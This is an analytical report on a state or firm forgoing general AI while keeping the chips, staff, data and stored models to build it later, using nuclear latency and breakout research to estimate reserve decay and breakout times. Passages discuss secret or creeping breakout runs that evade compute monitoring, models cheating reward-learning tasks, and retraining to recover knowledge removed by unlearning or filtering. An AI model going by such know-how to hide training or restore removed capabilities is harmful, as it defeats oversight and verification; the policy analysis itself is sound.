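# Keeping the capacity to build general AI while using only narrow AI

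## Forgoing general AI while staying able to build it

Narrow-only restraint is a policy of building and using AI systems that each serve one domain, while forgoing the development of general AI. General AI means AI that can do most intellectual work across domains, including AI research. A government that adopted the policy might pay for separate models to predict protein shapes, forecast storms and suggest new battery materials, but train no general system. It could keep its large data centres, since the narrow models need some of that computing power anyway, and keep employing engineers who know how to manage very large training runs. If the policy later looked like a mistake, or a rival made it untenable, the government could reverse it and start building general AI.

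Those data centres and engineers, together with the data and any older models in storage, make up a reserve. The restraining actor, which may be a state or a firm, holds the reserve as insurance, because giving something up is easier to defend if one can get it back. It is less clear whether the reserve would work, because the actor has to be able to use it quickly enough to matter, and rivals, who can see at least part of it, may not believe it is meant as insurance.

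There seems to be no study of exactly this policy. The nearest experience is with states that could build nuclear weapons and have not. *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, Pilat's report on a 2014 workshop of specialists, traces the worry about such states to the first American plans for controlling atomic energy in the 1940s. Much of the useful vocabulary comes from research on these states, though only some of that research applies to AI.

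### Where narrow ends

A narrow system cannot take on arbitrary tasks. A protein-structure model, for example, predicts a shape from a sequence of amino acids and cannot write a legal brief, however the input is worded. General AI cannot be described so cleanly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no single definition of it. The editors note that most definitions describe a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Performance, range and autonomy are all matters of degree, so a government that promises to use only narrow AI is promising to stay below a threshold that depends on all three and has not been specified.

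Making narrow tools out of general models further blurs the border between narrow and general AI. A laboratory can take a general language model, train it further on chemistry papers and sell the result as a chemistry assistant. The product has a narrow purpose, but much of the model's general ability may remain. If the restraining actor allows such tools, its narrow sector will depend on the general AI it has given up. It could instead require developers to train models from scratch on data from one domain. Many protein and weather models could meet that rule, but the actor would lose many other useful products. Coding assistants are especially hard to classify because writing software can be described as a single domain but is also a large part of the daily work of AI research.

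The other practice is joining tools together. Suppose an operator connects a hundred narrow systems through a program that chooses which one to use, reads the result and picks the next step. Each system could pass an inspection while the combination did work that none of them could do alone. The combination's abilities depend mostly on the connecting program. If that program can plan well in any domain, it is itself the general system. A rule about individual models would miss this problem, and a rule about whole systems would require someone to track how operators connect their tools, which can change from week to week.

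The distinction between narrow and general AI is still meaningful, since a storm forecaster is clearly narrow. But as the line between them blurs, an actor that forgoes general AI can keep more of its ability to build it, and even improve that ability, through ordinary narrow work.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency is having the technology and skill to make nuclear weapons without having made them. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing plutonium, the two routes to the explosive material. By that test, 32 states have had latency at some time, and only ten of them went on to obtain weapons. Lodgaard, reviewing Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024), reports similar totals for 1939 to 2012. Ten countries built weapons, ten more could make enough material for at least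 one bomb, and thirteen got only as far as gram quantities in a laboratory.

States that could build nuclear weapons thus fairly often stop short of doing so, but fewer gain that ability without ever having a weapons programme. Of the 22 states in Whitlark and Mehta's count that never obtained weapons, 17 had a weapons programme at some point. The other five, including Canada and Spain, had only energy programmes.

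*Never Say Never Again* (Levite, 2002) places nuclear hedging between pursuing the bomb and giving it up. It defines hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, "a viable option for the relatively rapid acquisition of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Bowen and Moran, 2015, *The implications of Iran's nuclear strategy*). A state can therefore hedge partly by bluffing. *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt, 2023) defines hedging more simply as latency plus intent. A firm that happens to own a lot of chips has latency with respect to general AI. If it keeps those chips so that it can resume general training, it is hedging, and so is anyone who uses only narrow AI but keeps a reserve for that purpose.

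A threshold state has latency so advanced that it could have a weapon soon after deciding to build one. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, put "soon" at roughly three to six months for a first device. On their rough scale, a merely latent state is more than two years from a weapon and an ordinary hedger more than six months, while a state that has already made the separate components may need weeks or less. They reserve "latency" for capability that builds up unintentionally. Eisenstadt applies the term to capability whatever the motive, and his broader usage suits AI better because outsiders can observe chips and hiring much more easily than plans.

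Breakout means abandoning restraint, openly or secretly, and building the forgone capability as fast as possible. Eisenstadt distinguishes overt breakout, in which a state uses its declared plants or leaves the treaty, from "sneak-out" at a hidden site, and adds "creep-out", a slow increase at plants that inspectors already visit. Levite and Dalton presume that building in secret takes longer, but say that the difference is very hard to estimate. In AI, the open form would be an announced training run, and the secret form might be a run in a data centre declared to be for weather forecasting. Creep-out may be the most likely form because the border between narrow and general AI is blurred. Each year's "narrow" model could do a little more than the last, without any single step that anyone would call a breach.

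Breakout time is the time from the decision to build a capability until it is usable. Nuclear analysts usually measure only the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon. Levite and Dalton write that a threshold posture also involves a warhead, a means of delivery, forces able to handle the weapons, and a strategy. The material gets most of the attention because it is comparatively easy to observe and count. Anyone who estimates breakout time in AI will be tempted to focus on counting chips for the same reason.

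Japan shows how much these assessments depend on judgement. According to Eisenstadt, it is the only country without nuclear weapons that can both enrich uranium and reprocess plutonium, and he thinks it could probably build weapons within a year. Levite and Dalton say within months. Opinions differ more widely on what Japan intends with these facilities. Eisenstadt says Japan has been hedging since the 1950s. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, Shaw's (2022) review of a book by the political scientist Vipin Narang, explains that Narang regards this as hedging for insurance, meaning that Japan would build the bomb if it lost its American security guarantee. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. One participant in Pilat's workshop held that Japan took up nuclear technology for industry and prestige and never decided on weapons.

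### How much to keep

An actor that forgoes general AI can keep almost none or almost all of its capacity to build it. Pilat describes a similar choice in nuclear disarmament, where an agreement could merely recognise the remaining capability to build weapons, approve and preserve it, or forbid it and dismantle as much of it as possible.

For AI, full dismantlement would mean selling the surplus chips or converting them to other work, deleting the general models and letting the teams disperse. Even then, some latency would remain in published methods and people's memories. Passive capability takes no effort. A government that wants good weather forecasts has data centres and people who train forecasting models, and those people could train other things, though the government may sincerely have no plan for that. The far end is a deliberately maintained reserve, in which the actor pays for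 more computing power than its narrow work needs, stores its old general models and keeps a team in practice. Pilat's report warns that people and facilities kept as a hedge need exercise and cannot simply be put into storage. This is awkward for narrow-only restraint, because the most realistic exercise for people who train general systems is to train one.

Deliberate reserves also differ in what would trigger their use. In Shaw's account of Narang, a "technical" hedger faces no acute threat and simply develops relevant technology. An insurance hedger's position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens". A "hard" hedger faces a threat, has no great-power guarantee, and lacks only agreement at home. Those who want to keep general AI in reserve would presumably choose insurance hedging and build it only if a rival does. Rivals would then know what to avoid. But this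 works only if the actor holding back can tell whether a rival has built general AI, and a secret training run is harder to notice than the end of an alliance.

Pilat's participants could not agree on whether corporations can have latent nuclear capability. Corporations plainly can have latent capability in AI, since private firms own large data centres and employ many of the people who know how to use them. But a firm can lose this capability more easily than a state can, because another company can buy the firm, or its best engineers can resign and take their skills to a competitor that never gave up building general AI.

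### Alone or together

A reserve's role depends on what rivals are doing. Under unilateral restraint, the actor holds back while its rivals keep building general AI, and the reserve is insurance against falling behind. Rivals who are already ahead have comparatively little to fear from a breakout, which would only bring a latecomer back into the race. The restraining actor worries that its reserve will prove too small or too slow.

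Under mutual restraint, rivals also forgo general AI, whether by treaty or by informal understanding. An owner's reserve capacity to build it still protects the owner, now against cheating by the others. But the owner could also use that capacity to cheat, so it remains a threat to the agreement, and the owner cannot remove the threat without giving up the protection.

Debates about nuclear disarmament have already faced the problem of giving up a weapon while staying able to build it. Pilat quotes the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, which describes strong technical capability in a fully disarmed world as the ultimate insurance against a breakout by an aggressor. His own report notes that latency, the ability to build weapons without having them, also allows instability in a crisis and a rapid reversal of disarmament in such a world. The same laboratory can provide the insurance and create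 these risks. Fuhrmann similarly finds that latency in existing latent states strengthens deterrence but also provokes conflict and arms races.

Real cases may well be mixed. Two leading powers could restrain each other while a third kept developing general AI. If both powers kept the ability to build it, they would feel safer about the third, but each would still worry about the other.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

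Most latent nuclear states have never had the bomb, but an actor that restricted itself to narrow AI now would be giving up general-purpose models that people already buy and use every day. Whether the best of these models count as general AI depends on the definition, but the actor would start much closer to general AI than the word "latency" suggests. South Africa, which built six nuclear devices and then gave them up, may be a better parallel than Japan. A country without general AI would also forgo, year after year, whatever benefits it would have brought to hospitals and factories, whereas a country loses nothing there by going without nuclear weapons. Pressure to abandon the policy would therefore come from ordinary economic life as well as from security crises.

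Trained models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, assumes a first-generation weapon requires 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium. A second weapon needs its own supply. A trained model is a file, so a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. This makes it very hard to verify that an actor has deleted its last copy, and a thief can take in an afternoon a model that took months to train. Running a model on a large scale still takes chips and electricity, which are physical and hard to hide in quantity, so computing power is the part of the reserve that most resembles fissile material.

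In AI, unlike with nuclear weapons, the level of capability that counts is largely relative to what rivals have. A bomb of 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a threshold state can stand still for a decade without its option losing much of its basic value. Under unilateral restraint in AI, the target is the rivals' best system, which keeps improving while the reserve sits idle. Mutual restraint would slow progress but probably not stop it, since chips would keep improving for narrow work and researchers would keep finding better training methods. The same reserve would then drift closer to general AI rather than fall behind, without anyone having decided that it should.

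Finally, there is no agreed sign that an actor has crossed the line. Nuclear analysts can point to a test explosion or to a stock of material large enough for a weapon, but both signs are imperfect. Levite and Dalton note that India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not begin to produce a stockpile of weapons components until the 1980s or early 1990s, while South Africa acquired its weapons in secret after American and Soviet pressure over its test site. AI lacks even an imperfect sign of this kind, because no event like a test explosion marks the point at which a system becomes general. Counting the arithmetic operations in a training run measures only the input, and better methods get more ability from the same input. Scores on tests of ability are closer to what matters, but an actor breaking out in secret will not publish them.

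Monitoring is harder for a related reason. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure in a small niche of the economy, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply entangled and often do the same things. Inspectors would therefore have to look into military and commercial secrets. This argument applies only partly to the distinction between narrow and general systems. Both can use the same chips, which makes monitoring harder, but training a leading general model takes far more computing power than most narrow models need, so a very large training run might still be noticeable.

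In the same volume, Miles Brundage sees the speed of the race as the main danger, which is a reason for almost any kind of restraint. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed. If every side held back but kept the capacity to build general AI, that period would last as long as the restraint did.

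## What has to be kept: compute, people, data and models

If restraint lasted for years, the reserve would have to last too, and some parts of it last much longer than others. A trained model is a file that does not change in storage. Chips wear out and become outdated, and a team that stops training large models gets out of practice. Narrow work maintains some of the reserve at no extra cost, but the restraining actor has to maintain the rest deliberately.

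### Compute

Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest run of known size took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's general model Grok 4. Developers seldom publish their figures, so the newest models may well have taken more. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in three months.

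Narrow models in science need far less compute. The European weather centre ECMWF trained its forecasting model in about a week on 64 chips, according to *AIFS* (2024). At the chips' full rated speed, that is at most about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, some 40,000 times less than Grok 4. The models in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026), which predict the forces between atoms, each took about 100 to 750 chip-hours to train, and a cluster of 200,000 such chips can supply 750 chip-hours in under fifteen seconds.

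The largest narrow models come closer. A materials model with 11.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in its first 1,000 measured steps, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). A run a hundred times as long would use 3 × 10²³. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, and *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) gives its training data as about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of units of data, a rule that *C3P* (2026) uses to compare models of bacterial genes. For Evo 2 that gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took over 200 times as much. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis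 of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, also finds that the largest biology runs used roughly 100 times less compute than frontier runs.

More compute might not help these models much. In the same survey, Epoch AI judges that the supply and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does. Growth in compute has also been slower. Compute for the top protein language models, which learn from sequences, has risen about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, and compute for specialised models such as AlphaFold has risen only about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, though Epoch AI gives wide error ranges for both figures. When Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it found none in biology, audio or game-playing, but concluded that a few video generators, including OpenAI's Sora, had probably passed that mark. An actor that counts video generation as narrow therefore has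 an ordinary commercial reason to own a very large cluster.

Running narrow models does not fill a large data centre either. A ten-day forecast from ECMWF's model takes about two and a half minutes on one chip, so fifty forecasts four times a day would occupy that chip for a little over eight hours. Groups like ECMWF can often borrow computing time. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) acknowledges time on shared supercomputers in Italy and Spain for a later version of the model.

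A frontier-sized cluster makes economic sense mainly for someone who also serves general models to the public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running its products. Strict narrow-only restraint would end both uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a looser version that would stop large new training runs but let people go on using existing models, so big clusters would still have a legitimate everyday use. Outside the leading laboratories, Epoch AI also finds chips being rented out and used to recommend videos or products. Physical simulation is a weaker justification for keeping a big cluster,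 because much of it needs more precise arithmetic than AI training does, and recent AI chips are not designed for that.

A cluster sized for narrow science may be large enough to build a general model, depending on how capable that model has to be. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a strong general model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than twice as much as Evo 2, the largest DNA model. A laboratory able to train Evo 2 therefore has roughly enough compute for the final training run of a model like R1. That might be enough to alarm a rival that is also holding back, but an actor holding back alone would still be far behind. The laboratory would also need compute for more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

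A count of chips can mislead if it ignores the links between them. In a large training run, each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and after every step the chips have to exchange their corrections to the parameters, which can be as large as the model itself. A chip answering a user's question sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could use this difference. Groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside could still run models but could not efficiently join a large training run. A data centre wired this way is a poor reserve for large training runs until someone rewires it. The paper also warns that methods for training across many sites are improving, and that clusters of around 5,000 chips might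 together carry out a large run.

Chips also fail. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, and traced most of them to hardware. An idle cluster would fail less often, but it would still need spare parts, current software and occasional testing to find out what no longer worked. Obsolescence is probably the larger problem. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a stock with 10% of the computing power sold in one quarter would have well under 1% of the computing power sold in a quarter three years later. An actor could accept this under mutual restraint, since old chips that work still do the same arithmetic, but under unilateral restraint it would have to keep buying new ones.

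### People

Money can replace old chips fairly quickly, but skill takes longer to replace. The best study of how a technical community might lose its skill is a chapter on nuclear weapons by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, a distinction that Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes from them. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could, so it passes mostly between people who work together. It can disappear if they stop practising and train no successors.

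MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, most of them American. Designers told them that a newcomer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The designers' computer programs ran to as many as a million lines but still left out some of the physics, so they considered a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured explosive yield pretty good. They used judgement to make up for what the programs left out, and one designer who tried to write that judgement down in a classified textbook found that he could not.

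Past efforts to copy the atomic bomb also suggest that written designs are not enough. Soviet scientists had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original had taken. The British team took five years, even though it included people who had worked on the American bomb. However, both countries also had to produce the plutonium, and Britain had much less money, so, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede, these figures do not isolate the effect of missing skill. They also concede that designers who opposed a ban on nuclear testing had a motive to say that their skills could not be preserved in writing.

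There is evidence against them too. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they only produced a design on paper, and the Soviet and British teams had struggled mostly with manufacturing, such as making explosive castings without cracks or bubbles.

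The most instructive episode for a reserve is the voluntary three-year halt to American nuclear tests that began in 1958. The laboratories kept their staff and computers, as an actor using only narrow AI might. Interviewees recalled that trust in the calculations rose during the halt, especially as some senior people left. A test after the halt showed that the designers had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen used to boost the explosion, affected many weapons, an error they had no way to discover while the halt lasted.

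Upkeep work does not fully solve this. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) calls for new prototypes on the grounds that extending the life of old warheads exercises only a limited set of design skills at a time. Christopher Ford, an arms-control specialist quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, warns that states planning to rebuild weapons in a crisis can find it "terribly hard" to relearn their design after a long absence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to undo. He recommends this erosion, which an actor keeping a reserve wants to prevent.

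Narrow AI work maintains much of the engineering skill needed to build general AI. ECMWF's developers split their weather model across chips and have tested the method on up to 2,048 of them. People who do that know how to keep a cluster busy and handle faults. But they get no practice in choosing the mix of text, code and other data for a general model, or in using small trials to predict how a run a thousand times larger will behave. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well, also requires skill in designing tasks and scoring rules so that a capable model can't score well by cheating. A team that works only on weather and proteins has few chances to learn how such models cheat.

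These skills are hard to do without. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that laboratories run many experiments ahead of a long training run so that they are sure of the method before they commit the compute. The same article notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet it was not markedly better than smaller competitors. Some observers suspect that it lacked their improvements in method, which would fit the idea that a reserve of chips would produce disappointing results without a practised team.

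Nobody seems to have measured how fast the skills fade. The nuclear case suggests that they fade over a generation or two. AI methods change within a year or two, so judgement about them should go out of date much sooner. Relearning should also be quicker, because someone training models can run a small experiment overnight, while a bomb designer might wait years for a test.

AI could also take over much of the work. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. MacKenzie and Spinardi had earlier considered the similar possibility that a country could buy machines and software that embody other people's skills. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras before 1991 but was still short of skilled people. A coding agent can do far more than a furnace because it has learned some of the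 research skill itself, so an actor that stores a capable one is in effect storing part of its workforce. But an agent that can do most AI research is general AI, which strict narrow-only restraint would forbid anyone to use before a breakout. The staff would then have to learn to direct it and notice its mistakes during an emergency. AI therefore probably reduces the number of people the reserve needs but makes the actor depend more on the few who can judge whether a training run is going well.

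### Data and methods

Narrow AI work maintains plenty of data, but most of it is the wrong kind for training a general model. Many biology models learn from public collections such as the Protein Data Bank, which Epoch AI found was used to train 159 of the 1,009 models whose training data it could identify. These records do not teach a model to write or reason in language. The text for a general model is cheap to store. Fifteen trillion tokens, or word fragments, at about four bytes each would fit on three or four large disks. An old collection lacks recent events and software, and some licences may lapse, but most of it stays useful for years.

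Environments for reinforcement learning become outdated faster. An environment is a set of tasks with an automatic way of scoring attempts, for example a faulty program and the tests that a repaired version has to pass. Environments become outdated because the surrounding software changes and because tasks that challenged one model are too easy for the next. The actor needs a strong model to test whether its tasks still suit one. Narrow systems for coding or mathematics would keep some environments in use, which is another reason the decision to allow those systems matters.

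Published methods remain available to everyone. Narrow biology models are fairly open. In Epoch AI's survey, 58 per cent came with code to run them and 28 per cent with the code used to train them. The leading developers of general AI keep much more secret. An actor that stops building general AI keeps the secrets it had when it stopped, in its code and its staff's memory, but learns later ones only if somebody publishes or leaks them.

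An actor that stops building general AI can miss new methods that greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released two years later, took about a fifth as much and is more capable. DeepSeek published much of its method, so an actor that had stopped in 2023 could have read about it. If DeepSeek had kept the method secret, the actor would have had to rediscover it or use more chips to make up the difference. If other actors also held back, the actor would fall behind more slowly.

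### Three kinds of model

A general model in storage needs almost no upkeep. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and the main costs are guarding it from thieves and maintaining software that can still run it. When the actor decides to break out, it has a working general system as soon as it can load the file onto enough chips, and it can use that system for research and train it further. The file does not decay, but the model falls behind as others advance. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. While such releases continue, a stored model gives its owner an advantage only as long as it is better than the open-weight models. Mutual restraint would presumably end the releases, but people would still have the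 copies they had already downloaded, so a great many actors would hold a small reserve without having planned one.

A general model restricted to one domain may be nearly as good a reserve as an unrestricted one. If the restriction is a filter that rejects questions outside chemistry, the owner can switch it off. Developers can also try to train unwanted knowledge out of a model, a process called unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the knowledge was gone. They retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 per cent of its original level, so most of the information had still been in the models.

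Leaving the material out of the training data from the beginning works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, although they could use the missing facts when someone supplied them in a question. This is encouraging if the worry is an outsider with a modest budget, but the restraining actor owns the model, has a large cluster, and could easily train on far more than 300 million tokens. Epoch AI also warns that anyone who has a model's files can recover the capability by training the model on the excluded data. Both experiments removed particular facts from models that remained general. Removing the ability to plan and reason across domains while keeping a useful chemistry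 assistant is a different problem, and it may have no solution if good chemistry depends on that ability.

Purpose-built narrow models are worth much less in a breakout. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of an existing one, most often ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Adapting ESM-2 to a new protein task takes little extra training because it already contains the relevant patterns. But it contains nothing about law or programming. Anyone who wanted a general model could use the same cluster and engineers, but would have to train the model almost from scratch.

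### Assembling an agent from services

Many narrow AI systems together might provide a general capability that none of them has alone. K. Eric Drexler made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes that advanced AI could develop as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of as one agent that pursues its own goals. AI research also consists of tasks, such as proposing a design, writing the code, running the training and checking the result. As developers automate these tasks, the collection comes to include a service that creates new services, so it can extend itself to any domain on request.

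Drexler offered this partly as reassurance, since people could have the benefits of general AI without building a general agent. But his argument also implies that an agent would by then be easy to build. Someone would only have to add a component that holds a goal, breaks it into tasks and calls the services in turn. If so, an actor that had used only services for years could still be close to building general AI.

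How much this matters depends on which services the actor allows. Models of proteins, storms and batteries could not be combined into an AI researcher, however many there were, but services that write code, design experiments and evaluate other models would come much closer. The argument also depends on the planner being easy to add, when most of the generality would lie in it. Developments since 2019 give some further reason for doubt, because companies trained general models on nearly everything and derived services from them, rather than assembling general ability from narrow services. An actor that starts with only narrow systems may therefore find assembly harder than Drexler's argument implies. But if the actor also has a general model in storage, it already has the missing planner, and its working services leave less to build.

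Direct measurements of decay are scarce outside chips, so most of the entries on it below are judgements.

| Ingredient | Upkeep | Decay | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High: power, repairs, fast links and new chips, of which narrow science justifies only a small part | Wear over years; a fixed stock falls about 2.5-fold a year relative to new sales | High for large sites, low for what the chips are doing |
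| People | High: salaries, plus practice on general models | Perhaps a year or two for judgement about current methods, longer for cluster engineering | Moderate: hiring is noticeable, skill is not |
| Text data | Low: storage and licences | Slow | Low |
| Training environments | Moderate: regular revision against a strong model | Fast | Low |
| Methods | Low if published; otherwise depends on retaining code and staff | Fast while rivals advance, slower under mutual restraint | Complete if published, otherwise very low |
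| Stored general model | Very low: security and working software | None in the file; falling rank against newer models | Very low |
| General model restricted to one domain | Low: everyday use pays for it | Same as for a stored general model | High for the product, low for the ability underneath |
| Purpose-built narrow models | Low: everyday use pays for them | Little general ability to lose | High where developers publish them |

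## How long it would take to build general AI from the reserve

A reserve works as insurance only if the actor can turn it into general AI before the delay does lasting harm. There is no standard estimate of how long that would take, but nuclear analysts have made similar estimates for decades, and much of their method applies here.

### The nuclear calculation

The time needed to make the material for a bomb is the enrichment work required, measured in separative work units (SWU), divided by the rate at which a plant does it. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written for the Washington Institute by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, estimates that one bomb requires about 5,000 SWU, starting from natural uranium. Iran's basic centrifuge did at best about one SWU a year, so the 9,000 machines then running would have needed 5,000/9,000 of a year, or between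 six and seven months. The deal cut the machines to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The same division gives almost exactly a year for that number.

Starting with partly enriched uranium shortens the time because some of the enrichment is already done. Heinonen's estimate for the 9,000 machines falls to three months if Iran starts with its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material, which is why the deal limited Iran's stock as well as its centrifuges. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded both limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran needed "probably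 less than one week". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025) calculated that one plant, Fordow, could turn Iran's 60 per cent stock into material for seven weapons in three weeks.

Besides enriching uranium, Iran would have had to build the weapon. When negotiators finished the deal, US intelligence allowed a year for this work and assumed that Iran could do it while enriching. Because the two jobs would run in parallel, the total was about a year, the time needed for the slower one, rather than the sum of the two. When enrichment time later fell to a week, the total fell much less, because building the weapon would still have taken several months to a year by American estimates.

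The one-year estimate of Iran's breakout time assumed that the country would use its declared plants, although the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought secret ones more likely. The estimate covered material for only one bomb of an untested design, and the Arms Control Association doubts that Iran would accept the consequences of a breakout for so little. It also measured Iran's capacity, not its intent. Between May 2019 and June 2020, breakout time fell from about a year to three to six months, with no sign that Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

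Such estimates also need a reliable count of what the state has. For the first time in over 15 years, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) gave no breakout time after the strikes of June 2025, because it could only have guessed how many centrifuges had survived and how much of the uranium Iran could still reach. Returning to the old limits could not have restored the full year of breakout time either, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges.

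### The same calculation for AI

An AI breakout has more stages than a nuclear one. The actor first prepares by taking chips off other work, linking them for training, and assembling staff and data. It then runs small experiments to settle the method. The main training run produces a model with broad knowledge, and post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to carry out tasks. The actor then tests what the model can do and how safely, and deploys enough copies on enough chips to be useful. The times for these stages mostly add up because most stages depend on the one before. Post-training, for example, needs a model that has already been through the main training run, whereas engineers can design a bomb while uranium is still being enriched.

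The main run is the easiest stage to calculate:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that a run achieves in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend some time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second together carry out 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, takes them 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With ten times as many chips, it takes about 15 days.

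Epoch AI's estimates provide more realistic inputs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's rated speed but has slower links and memory. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s by July. The training compute needed may also have grown since Grok 4. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table below assumes 35 per cent utilisation. At 15 per cent, every run would take 2.3 times as long.

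| Training run | 5,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1.1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 27 days | 1.3 days | 3 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 9 years | 167 days | 15 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (estimate for 2026) | 24 years | 435 days | 40 days |

A cluster of 5,000 chips, which a well-funded programme of narrow science might own, could therefore train a model like R1 in a month but could not train a frontier model. The runs of a year or more are also unrealistic, because someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. For similar reasons, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to stop getting longer around 2027.

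The final training run is also a small part of the work. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. (Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.) Spending on rented chips is roughly proportional to hours of use, so these percentages can be used to estimate how long the whole effort would take. If the final run occupies a cluster for 15 days, the whole effort occupies it for about 67 days at MiniMax's percentage and 158 days at OpenAI's. On 100,000 chips, where the final run takes 167 days, the whole effort takes about two years at MiniMax's percentage and nearly five at OpenAI's.

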